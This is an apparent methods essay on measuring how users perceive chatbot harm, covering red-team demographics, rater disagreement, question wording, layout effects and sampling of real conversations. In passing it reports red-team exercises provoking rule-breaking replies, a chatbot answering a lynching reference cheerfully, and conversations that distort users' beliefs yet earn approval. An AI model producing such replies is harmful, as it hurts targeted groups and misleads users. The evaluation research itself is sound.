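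A computer program randomly assembled the instructions for each attack. They specified which safety rule the attacker should make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a target group defined by ethnicity, gender or both. Raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not".

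Members of the targeted group normally rated these conversations, but Weidinger and colleagues also gave some to outsiders for comparison. Insiders said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of cases, and outsiders in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

These separate figures are safer to quote than the combined ones. The paper gives outsiders a combined rate of 30 percent in its text and 39 percent in its table. Both look wrong, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of the rates it combines.

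The 9-point gap on hate speech is also less certain than it looks. Only 17 percent of the conversations were rated by both insiders and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations, some of which may have been worse than others. The raters' written reasons do suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the attacker wrote something hateful and the chatbot failed to push back.

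If the gap is real, its effect on a prevalence claim depends on the size of the targeted group. Suppose the group makes up a tenth of users. At STAR's rates, 41.9 percent of all users would say the chatbot broke the rule. A team with no members of the group would report 41 percent, less than one point too low. A team made up entirely of the group, like STAR's insiders, would report 50 percent, about 8 points too high. Leaving out a small minority therefore barely changes the overall percentage, even though it excludes the people the insult was aimed at.

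Larger gaps can appear in single conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of 25 White raters. With so few raters, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points, and Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration. But even a 20-point gap would justify controlling for ethnicity in conversations about lynching.

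Weidinger and colleagues found less reason to match attackers to the groups they attacked. Attackers who belonged to the targeted group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of attacks, compared with 29 percent for attackers who didn't, which is no clear difference.

### Age, gender, ethnicity and education

Most outputs aren't aimed at anyone in particular, and the evidence on whether demographics predict harm judgments is much less consistent for these outputs. Most of it comes from two sets of ratings, DICES and POPQUORN.

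*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot. In one part, DICES-350, every rater judged the same 350 conversations, so differences between raters can't come from what they read. The researchers planned to have 120 US raters, ten for each of the twelve combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups.

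The recruiters found 123 people, and Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest group, compared with about 35 if the cells had been equal. This imbalance existed before the removals, when 56 of the 123 were Generation Z. The removals did upset the nearly equal balance of men and women, because 14 of the 61 men failed the checks, compared with 5 of the 62 women.

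Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with a larger set of 990 conversations that people in the United States and India had rated. They used a multilevel model to analyse about 101,000 judgments by 252 people. Such a model estimates how strict each rater is, how bad each conversation is, and how much a rater's traits add. It can also include interactions, so that gender, for example, can have a different effect in each ethnic group.

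They conclude that ethnicity and gender had little clear effect on their own but mattered in combination. East Asian women called conversations unsafe less often than East Asian men did, while White and South Asian women called them unsafe more often than men of the same ethnicity. The difference for South Asian women could be due to chance.

The conclusion about ethnicity is doubtful. It comes from the model with interactions, where each basic ethnicity figure describes only a reference group within that ethnicity, such as men, and not everyone in it. In the simpler model without interactions, South Asian raters were clearly more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian raters were clearly less likely. These differences may not be effects of ethnicity, because many of the South Asian raters probably worked from India and the model has no term for country.

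Some of the most striking results also come from very few people. Among the ten Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating was 33 percentage points higher for conversations that experts considered extreme than for those they considered benign. The difference among White raters was 11 points.

POPQUORN, described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), includes 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 people rated for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens recruited these raters from Prolific, although *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* names Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents, as the source. They used a Prolific service that matches a sample to the US population on sex, age and race but not education, which helps explain how the raters could match the census on race and still include so many graduates.

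| Trait | DICES | POPQUORN |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | No clear difference overall | No clear difference between men and women |
| Age | Younger raters object more | Raters over 60 object more |
| Ethnicity | South Asian raters object more than White raters, East Asian raters less; Black raters not clearly different | Black raters object more than White raters |
| Education | No clear effect overall | No clear effect |

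Age predicts harm judgments in opposite directions in the two collections. The text of Homan and colleagues' paper is inconsistent on this point, but their tables and plots show older raters calling fewer conversations unsafe. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to the way Reddit users write, an explanation that wouldn't apply to a chatbot's replies. An evaluator with too many young raters therefore can't tell from these studies whether her percentage is too high or too low.

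Pei and Jurgens's results are weaker than their significance tests suggest. Their analysis allows for some comments being more offensive than others but not for some raters being stricter than others, even though each person rated about 50 comments. Fifty ratings from one strict person aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's age group. If a fifth of the variation in ratings comes from differences in strictness, the standard errors for group differences should be larger by a factor of

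√(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 3.3.

None of the group differences would then pass the usual test. Pei and Jurgens also chose mostly borderline comments because they expected background to matter more in those cases.

The POPQUORN results suggest that having too many graduates on a red team would change its average rating very little. People with graduate degrees rated comments 0.05 points higher than people who had finished high school, and people with college degrees rated them slightly lower. Suppose a red team is 67 percent graduates, compared with roughly 43 percent of users, as estimated earlier. Even if graduates' ratings differed from everyone else's by a quarter of a point, that imbalance of 24 percentage points would move the average by only 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

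### How much demographics explain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement about the same text is associated with each demographic trait. No single trait accounted for more than 1.7 percent of it in the DICES dataset, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN, or 6.2 percent in D3CODE, which includes raters from different countries. Two raters from the same demographic group agreed only slightly more often than two from different groups, by at most 3.1 percentage points, when raters overall agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time.

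Homan and colleagues report a higher figure, with demographics and the phase of data collection together accounting for 28 percent of the variation. But the last phase contained more unsafe conversations by design, so part of that figure reflects what people read rather than who they were. The spread in strictness between raters is a more useful measure, and it was almost as large after the model accounted for demographics as before.

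A trait that explains very little can still go with a gap worth knowing about. Suppose a third of ratings are "unsafe", as in DICES, and a trait divides people into two equal groups. If 39 percent of one group and 27 percent of the other call a conversation unsafe, the trait explains less than 2 percent of the variation. Knowing which group someone belongs to would hardly help to predict that person's answer. But a team with 70 percent from the first group instead of 50 would be off by

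0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points.

Wang and colleagues make a similar point about AI models that predict ratings. Each rating combines how people in general see the text, a shift for the rater's group, and a personal difference that demographics can't explain. Averaging over many raters shrinks the personal differences but leaves the group shift, so giving the models raters' demographics improved predictions of averages but made little difference to predictions for individuals. However, their "population" is everyone who rated the text, so better predictions of its average don't show how users would judge the text.

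The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used about 112,000 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people to train a model to predict each person's ratings from that person's other ratings. They then added one trait at a time: gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also assigned people to groups at random. None of the traits significantly improved the predictions. On a standard accuracy score out of 100, for example, predictions for women scored 62.2 without trait information, 62.3 with gender and 62.4 with random groups.

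Demographics may still be related to harm judgments. The model already had some of each person's ratings. Someone who has flagged most of the last 15 comments will probably flag the next one, and knowing that she is 70 adds little to that prediction.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the finding with ratings from the same source. They argue that about 20 ratings per person are too few to learn anyone's habits, and that traits have to be combined. Their model, which combined education, politics, age, gender and several other traits, scored 64.5 for toxicity, compared with 54.3 for a model that learned each rater separately. Much of that advantage may come from the weakness of the comparison model. When they used a different method of representing the text (RoBERTa), a model with no information about the raters scored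 61.3 for toxicity. On a separate set of hate-speech ratings, it scored 70.2, compared with 71.0 for the model with demographics.

Zhang and Çöltekin also try to rank the traits. Their model places raters with similar judgments close together, and they check how often a person's nearest neighbours share a trait, compared with chance. In the hate-speech data, neighbours shared a level of education 2.6 times as often as chance would predict. The ratio was also 2.6 for political position, but only 1.2 for ethnic category. An evaluator might conclude that she should set quotas on education and politics but not on ethnicity.

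I don't think the ranking supports that. Two raters picked at random shared an ethnic category 69 percent of the time, because most were White, so even perfect clustering would have given a ratio of only about 1.5. The maximum for education was about 4. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect clustering, education scores 0.51, ethnicity 0.45 and politics 0.30.

### Whether a different sample picks a different model

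A developer may care less about percentages than about which model to release. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) makes it possible to check whether that decision depends on the sample. In the study, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The scores measure preference, not harm, although Kirk and colleagues asked for many of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects.

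The ranking changed with the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, one Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But some of this is chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the top ten models shared first preference fairly evenly, so a subgroup of that size can produce a different ranking even if its tastes are the same. The ranking also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

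Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small sample choose its favourite model, then checked how well that choice suited everyone else. They used US and British samples that Prolific had matched to the census. In the United States, a sample of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole population than a mixed sample of the same size. A sample of 100 White people chose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't White. The overall average would not have shown this difference, because most of the population is White.

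Samples of 10 or 20 people also picked a poor model more often than larger samples did. No model was a consensus choice. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite when shown beside three others.

This suggests that sampling a red team from the wrong country is more likely to distort a ranking than a moderate imbalance of age or gender within the right country.

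### Weak prediction helps and hurts quotas

If demographics predict harm judgments weakly, a demographic imbalance distorts the results only slightly. In DICES-350, the share of Generation Z raters was about 14 percentage points higher than its equal design called for. If those raters objected 10 points more often than everyone else, the overall rate would be 1.4 points too high. Few decisions about a chatbot depend on a difference that small. A company whose red team has too few people from one age group can fairly argue that its results are probably still usable.

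For the same reason, filling demographic quotas corrects little error. Perfect age quotas would have removed those 1.4 points but not any error from other sources. If a company excuses its unfilled quotas on the grounds that demographics predict harm judgments only weakly, it can't reasonably cite filled quotas as evidence that its results hold for users.

Even in the 2024 US election polls, demographic weighting removed only about a third of the error, and demographics probably predict votes better than they predict harm ratings.

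This doesn't prove that quota samples are badly biased. Most of the variation that demographics don't explain could be carelessness, mood or personal taste, which cause bias only if they also affect who takes part. In the invented example with the 9-point error, AI use explained about 9 percent of the variation in judgments, more than any demographic trait did in Wang and colleagues' study. We don't know whether any real trait combines such a large gap in judgments with such a large imbalance between the sample and the population.

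Demographic quotas do little to improve estimates of the percentage of all users who perceive harm, but they are still useful when the claim is about a particular group or when the output insults one.

### Attitudes predict more than identity

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied why people judge social media posts as they do. They asked 641 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English, the dialect spoken by many Black Americans.

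The table below shows the results for how offensive people found the five anti-Black posts. The last column gives the share of the variation in people's ratings that is linked to each trait, calculated from the published associations.

| Trait | People who found the posts more offensive | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Those with fewer such beliefs | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Those who believe it more strongly | 20% |
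| Support for free offensive speech | Those who support it less | 16% |
| Politics | Liberals | 14% |
| Gender | Women | About 2.5% |
| Race | Black raters | About 1% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because averaging each person's ratings over five posts removes much of the noise. The percentage for race is low partly because only 13 percent of the raters were Black. Within the table, though, politics explains several times as much as race or gender.

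Some of the beliefs are almost the same as the judgment. The questions about racist beliefs essentially measure whether someone thinks racism is still a problem, and someone who thinks it isn't will naturally see less wrong with a racist post. Politics is further removed from the rating, so its 14 percent is more informative. However, when Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of the anti-Black posts, but politics was not among the significant associations they report.

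Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but they rated swearing and African American English as more offensive. A red team with too many liberals could therefore overstate how many users object to racist replies and understate how many object to crude ones. If an evaluator averaged over both kinds of reply, the errors might cancel out and make the overall figure look accurate.

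### Better candidates for quotas

Politics is the strongest candidate because it predicts harm judgments and also seems to be related to who takes part. Sap and colleagues prescreened people for political diversity but still ended up with 59 percent liberals and 29 percent conservatives. In Mercer's study of bogus respondents, genuine opt-in panel members also leaned Democratic. Suppose two thirds of testers are liberal but only half of users are, and liberals flag a reply 24 percentage points more often than others do. The red team's flag rate would then be 4 points higher than the users' rate, and quotas on age and gender would correct this only to the extent that they also balanced politics.

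AI use is the next candidate. People who do paid tasks online probably use AI more than other users do, and a company can look up how often its own users open the chatbot. But we lack evidence that heavy users judge harm differently. They might be harder to shock, or quicker to notice when a reply is worse than usual. Kirk and colleagues' published data include how often each participant used language models, so a researcher could at least check whether frequent users score replies differently.

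Experience of being targeted is harder to use as a quota variable. It could affect who takes part, since someone who has been harassed may stop at the content warning. It probably affects judgment too, but doesn't always make people more likely to perceive harm. Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 raters by Kumar and colleagues, in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call a post toxic, while people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to, possibly because they had become used to abuse. An evaluator would need to ask separately about being targeted and about seeing others targeted.

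| Trait | Related to taking part? | Related to harm judgments? | Share among users known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Yes, volunteers lean left | Yes, but the direction depends on the content | Roughly, from surveys |
| AI use | Probably | Unknown | Yes, from company records |
| Being targeted | Probably | Probably, with mixed evidence | No |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Unknown | Strongly, for racist posts | No |

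In the table, traits closer to the harm judgment predict it better, but less is known about how common they are among users. For example, no census counts the people who think hate speech does harm. To set a quota for them, an evaluator would first have to survey a good random sample of users, and she could instead have that sample judge the chatbot's replies.

A researcher can use a small pilot to choose which traits to set quotas on. If 200 raters all judge the same conversations and answer questions about a dozen traits, she can calculate the gap in judgments for each trait and multiply it by a plausible imbalance in the sample. Suppose frequent AI users flag replies 15 points less often than other people and are overrepresented by 25 points, while women flag them 3 points more often than men and are overrepresented by 10. Leaving AI use uncontrolled would lower the overall flag rate by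 almost 4 points, while leaving gender uncontrolled would raise it by 0.3. She should do this separately for each kind of content, because a trait like politics could increase flagging for one kind and decrease it for another, and a single average could hide this. She should ask about beliefs after the ratings, so that the questions don't prompt raters to think about racism or free speech before they judge.

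## Choosing the conversations and the question

A harm study samples both people and conversations, and demographic quotas apply only to the people. An evaluator could recruit a team that matches a chatbot's users on every trait and still learn little about the harm those users encounter, if she shows the team conversations that users rarely have. She also has to decide what to ask about each conversation, and that choice can change the result more than a typical demographic imbalance does.

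### What red teams provoke and what users complain about

Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of their STAR conversations with those of two earlier red-teaming exercises and with real complaints. The exercises were Anthropic's from 2022 and a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where participants attacked eight models. The complaints were conversations from 2023 that users had flagged for a chatbot's unwanted behavior.

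The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to sort them into 20 clusters of similar conversations, and named each cluster's topic. The table merges some of the clusters.

| Topic | User complaints | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | <1% | <1% | 1% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | <1% | <1% | 0% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | 1% |
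| Crime, drugs and other malicious acts | 4% | 45% | 9% | 7% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 3% | 25% | <1% |
| Bias, racism and hate | 6% | 15% | 7% | 51% |
| Everything else | 32% | 32% | 40% | 39% |

Advice, software and refusals make up 55 percent of the complaints but 2 percent of the STAR conversations and 4 percent of Anthropic's. Each red team would have had to change the topic of 55 to 70 percent of its conversations to match the complaints across all 20 clusters.

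STAR's attackers concentrated on race and gender because they were instructed to. Attackers in the other two exercises had more freedom but still concentrated on a few topics, such as crime in Anthropic's exercise and personal data in DEF CON's. Practical limits also caused some of the mismatch. For example, STAR's attackers couldn't upload files, which ruled out conversations about images.

Complaints aren't a fair sample of harm either. People flag a chatbot for giving bad advice or refusing a reasonable request, which may be annoying but not harmful. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions and gets them is unlikely to complain. Users may even like replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated,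 those with moderate or severe potential to do this got a thumbs-up more often than average.

An evaluator therefore can't use the comparison to estimate what share of real harm involves racism or crime. It does show that three well-known red teams barely covered the subjects users complained about most, apart from refusals at DEF CON.

### From a red team's rate to users' exposure

Suppose raters call 40 percent of a red team's provoked conversations harmful. In ordinary use, 0.5 percent of conversations resemble the provoked ones, and raters would call 0.1 percent of the rest harmful. (All three figures are invented.) The rate in use is

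0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%,

or about one conversation in 330. The red team's figure is more than 130 times as high, even if its raters are a perfect sample of users.

The red team measured only the 40 percent. The share of real conversations that resemble the provoked ones, here 0.5 percent, matters just as much, and the evaluator can get it only from records of real use. If that share were 2 percent, the rate in use would be 0.9 percent.

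A third of the harmful conversations in this example are ordinary ones, which the red team never examined. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot until only 20 percent of provoked conversations are harmful. The red team would report that harm had halved, but users' exposure to harm would fall by only a third, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The calculation also assumes that attackers' and users' conversations on the same subject are equally harmful. STAR encouraged its attackers to keep going for 10 to 15 turns. A user who asks a similar question once and then moves on will probably see fewer harmful replies.

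Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how testers provoke it, score its replies and sample the tests. Changing any of these testing choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### More raters or more conversations

Even when an evaluator picks the right kind of conversation, her result depends on which ones she happens to pick. Designers of school tests have a similar problem when they decide how many essays to set and how many people should mark each one. They use generalizability theory to split the variation in scores into parts and work out how much of each part remains after averaging. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports that scores became more reliable with more writing tasks, whether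 people or AI models did the marking.

Suppose R raters each judge the same I conversations, answering 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. Each answer reflects how strict the rater is, how bad the conversation is, and a residual, which covers that person's particular reaction to that conversation as well as any carelessness. If the raters and conversations are random draws, then

variance of the average = rater variance/R + item variance/I + residual variance/(R × I),

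where an item is a conversation. A strict rater is strict about every conversation she reads, so only adding other raters can average out her strictness. In the same way, a bad conversation looks worse than average to the whole team, and only adding other conversations can average that out.

Take variances of 0.04 for raters, 0.06 for conversations and 0.12 for the residual. They add up to 0.22, which is the variance of yes-or-no answers when about a third of them are yes. With 100 raters and 20 conversations, the standard error is

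√(0.04/100 + 0.06/20 + 0.12/2,000) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 percentage points.

| Design | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters, 20 conversations | 2,000 | 5.9 points |
| 200 raters, 20 conversations | 4,000 | 5.7 points |
| 100 raters, 40 conversations | 4,000 | 4.4 points |
| 100 raters, each judging 20 out of 400 conversations | 2,000 | 2.5 points |

Doubling the number of raters barely reduces the standard error. With only 20 conversations, it would still be 5.5 points even with an unlimited number of raters. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 ratings as independent would report a standard error of about 1 point, when the actual error is nearly six times as large.

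The last design takes no more rating work than the one in the top row, because each rater still judges 20 conversations. But each conversation gets only five ratings, which is too few to estimate what share of users would object to it.

If the evaluator's claim is only about the 20 conversations she chose, the item variance drops out of the formula. The standard error is then 2.1 points, and extra raters are worth paying for. She needs more conversations to generalise from those 20 to everything the chatbot says.

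Real variances depend on what the raters are judging. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Differences between the responses accounted for about 27 percent of the variance in ratings, the same share as in the invented example. The rest came from disagreement among the experts and from measurement error. For ratings of boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the share was 9 percent. When raters disagree that much about the same responses, adding raters helps more than it does in the table.

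*Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how individual people react to particular texts, more than from the traits of the raters or the texts alone. This variation is part of the residual, which averaging shrinks fastest because the formula divides it by the total number of ratings.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) seems to give the opposite advice, recommending more ratings per item as an efficient way to reach statistical significance. This is probably because it measures something different. Its recommendation applies to measures that are sensitive to how people's answers to each item are distributed, and estimating that distribution takes several answers per item. An evaluator who wants one average over many conversations doesn't need several answers for each.

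The formula accounts only for chance variation. Using four hundred provoked conversations would produce a precise estimate for provoked conversations, but it would not reduce the difference between them and ordinary use.

### Rules, offence and harm

Weidinger and colleagues asked raters whether the chatbot had broken a particular rule. A rater can answer yes without minding the reply, and a reply that breaks no rule can still hurt someone. The raters' written reasons often read like legal arguments about whether a story about discrimination promotes it, whether a disclaimer excuses a stereotype, or whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity. STAR's insiders were applying a policy when they said that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of cases, so the figure doesn't show how often they felt harmed.

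An evaluator who tries to make the task more objective by asking only about facts, such as whether a reply generalises about an ethnic group, and then working out for herself whether it breaks a rule may find too many violations. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) found that AI models trained on factual labels judged differently from models trained on people's direct judgments of whether something broke a rule. The models trained on factual labels predicted too many violations, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. People evidently allow for exceptions that the factual questions don't capture.

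Raters have to predict other people's opinions to answer "Would this offend people?", but can answer "Does this harm you?" from their own experience. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked for both kinds of judgment in *Just a Strange Pic*. They recruited 637 people from Prolific, spread over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and showed each of them about 50 images from a set of 1,000, which AI had generated from prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful output. Raters scored how harmful they personally found each image and how harmful others would find it, and the researchers coded the answers from 0 to 4.

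| Raters | Harm to themselves | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Every group expected the images to be more harmful to others than to themselves, but the groups differed less when rating harm to others. Black raters scored the images 0.39 points higher than White raters did for harm to themselves, but only 0.19 points higher for harm to others. The difference between women and men fell from 0.21 points to 0.08. An evaluator making a difference claim could therefore halve or double the gap by changing only the question.

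Women scored harm to themselves higher than men did, and the difference stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed the 350 images that were sexual or about gender. This suggests that those images don't explain most of the difference.

The form didn't say who "others" were. If raters were thinking of people like their fellow raters, they overestimated the harm, because they guessed that others would perceive more harm than their fellow raters reported for themselves. They may instead have been thinking of children or people with traumatic memories, and their guesses could be right. Either way, a company that reports answers to the "others" question as what users find harmful is reporting testers' guesses about other people.

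Raters also agreed more about harm to others (0.66 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) than about harm to themselves (0.57), although the paper's text has this reversed. This makes sense if people have similar ideas of what society finds offensive but differ in what bothers them. If so, an evaluator who chose the question with higher agreement would learn less about her raters' own opinions.

It is better to ask both questions and report the answers separately. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a form that does this and, when raters choose "unsure" about harm to themselves, asks them to explain why.

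### How layout and wording change the answers

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" something or if it should "allow" it. Opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, which is a problem for harm ratings because they ask for opinions.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of how questions are arranged on the screen, which looks like an even more trivial choice. They randomly assigned 917 Prolific members in the United States to one of five layouts. Everyone got the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets in every layout.

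| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both options on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first and then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first and then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

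People reported the least hate speech and offensive language when both options were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In layouts with two full passes, people found less of whatever they looked for second, possibly because they were tired.

The highest figure for hate speech is 6.7 points above the lowest, while the surplus of young raters in DICES-350 would have caused an error of only 1.4 points in the earlier calculation. Quotas can't correct for layout, because random assignment had already made the five groups alike. These results also don't show which layout gives the right answer.

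Using AI models as raters makes this problem worse. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 task designs, which varied the order of the questions, whether tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence. Repeated runs of the same model and design usually agreed closely, but the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across all combinations of model and design. The standard deviation between task designs was about 5.6 points for the AI models and about 3 for people.

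An evaluator who runs the same AI rater three times and gets the same answer would still need to try other reasonable designs to find out whether the result depends on her choice of design. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording an AI judge's instructions without changing their meaning could move the share of replies it rated harmful by more than 20 percentage points.

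### When agreement isn't enough

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that labelling should meet the same standards as any other measurement. Researchers should define the concept, build a way of measuring it, and then check that the results are repeatable and capture the concept. In practice, teams rely mainly on whether raters agree, though many also check some labels by hand. Agreement is weak evidence that the labels capture the concept, because raters can all misread a question in the same way.

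Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed 10 researchers, and identified five sources of bad labels. Applied to a red team, they are:

- **Error.** A rater ignores the instructions.
- **Ambiguity.** The instructions don't say whether fiction counts.
- **Impossibility.** The transcript leaves out a picture that the user uploaded, so nobody could judge the reply.
- **Subjectivity.** The answer depends on the rater's own values.
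- **Identity.** The rater isn't one of the people whose opinion the evaluator wants.

Demographic quotas address only identity, and they do so only in part. A more diverse team would still be confused by the ambiguity about fiction, which better instructions would fix.

Evaluators also have to decide how much text each rating should cover. One of the researchers in the interviews had labelled trial transcripts and had to choose whether a remark broken up by interruptions counted once or three times. With chatbots, the choice is between rating single replies and rating whole conversations. STAR conversations averaged about 16 turns, or roughly eight chatbot replies. If 5 percent of replies were harmful, independently of each other, then

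1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

of conversations would contain at least one. Two evaluators could report harm rates of 5 and 34 percent for the same chatbot, and both would be right.

Few researchers check whether a rater would give the same answer twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting such a check. Without one, an evaluator can't tell lasting differences of opinion from passing lapses. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model of labelling with separate terms for a rater's stable tendencies and for temporary influences such as fatigue or distraction. If half the people who flag a reply on Monday wouldn't flag it on Friday, the evaluator should be careful about describing them as a group of users who find it harmful.

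### Judging a conversation you provoked

Attackers sometimes judge their own conversations. In STAR, before anyone else rated a conversation, the attacker recorded whether the chatbot had broken the rule. An attacker who has spent 15 turns trying to extract an insult isn't surprised when it arrives, and may be pleased. She could overrate the harm because the insult shows she succeeded, or underrate it because she asked for it. A user who gets the same insult while asking for help with a job application didn't seek or expect it.

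A separate rater doesn't have the attacker's stake in the result, but can still see the provocation. Some of STAR's raters argued that the attacker was to blame for tricking the chatbot, even though their instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Wang, Díaz and colleagues had the reverse problem. They told raters to concentrate on the images, but many also judged the person who wrote the prompt, as in the comment "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes".

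Raters also know what the study is for. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, because a rejected task can cost them money. People hired to find harmful replies have a similar reason to label replies as harmful.

These influences might lead raters to report more harm than users would, but users can also miss harm that an outsider would notice. Sharma and colleagues found people who sent personal messages the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rater reading the transcript might have objected before the user did. An evaluator who makes a claim about what users perceive should therefore say when users would perceive it.

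### Sampling conversations from real use

The best remedy is to separate attackers from raters and draw at least some of the rated conversations at random from real use. Attackers can keep looking for failures, which they are good at, while the random sample shows how often users run into them.

Harmful conversations may be rare, so the sample has to be large. At the 0.3 percent rate in the earlier example, 2,000 random conversations would contain about six harmful ones. To get a 95 percent margin of 0.1 percentage points either way, the evaluator would need about 11,500 conversations. Finding no harm in a small sample also proves little. Kaur calculates that finding no harm in 520 prompts is 77 percent as likely when the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 2,000, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

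The evaluator can save work by having an AI model sort the conversations first. Suppose the model marks 2 percent as suspicious, and these include 80 percent of the harmful ones. She then gives human raters 1,000 of the marked conversations and 1,000 of the others, and weights each group by its share of real use. Her estimate would be about as precise as one from 4,750 conversations drawn at random.

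The raters have to read some conversations that the AI model didn't mark, because otherwise they would never see the fifth of the harm it missed. They also shouldn't see the model's labels. Munir and colleagues report that people who check an AI's labels tend to confirm any that look plausible.

The main obstacle is privacy. Real conversations contain names, illnesses and family quarrels, and users didn't write them for a panel of strangers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations using Clio, a privacy-preserving tool in which AI rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow users across conversations. They found a risk of severely distorting the user's sense of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That figure is based on an AI model's ratings, which may depend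 on how the researchers worded its instructions.

A company could ask users for permission to show their conversations to raters. But people will probably hold back the ones that embarrassed or upset them most, so the sample would be self-selected, like a sample of volunteers. The company could have an AI model remove identifying details from the conversations, though those details might be what made a reply hurtful. Or it could ask randomly chosen users to rate a conversation they have just had. Nobody else would need to read it, and the rating would come from the person who received the reply, but many users would ignore the request.

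If none of this is possible, the company can still count the topics in its real traffic and publish each topic's share. An evaluator could then write test conversations about recipes, code, job applications and other topics in roughly the same proportions.

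## Weighting and modeling the results toward the user population

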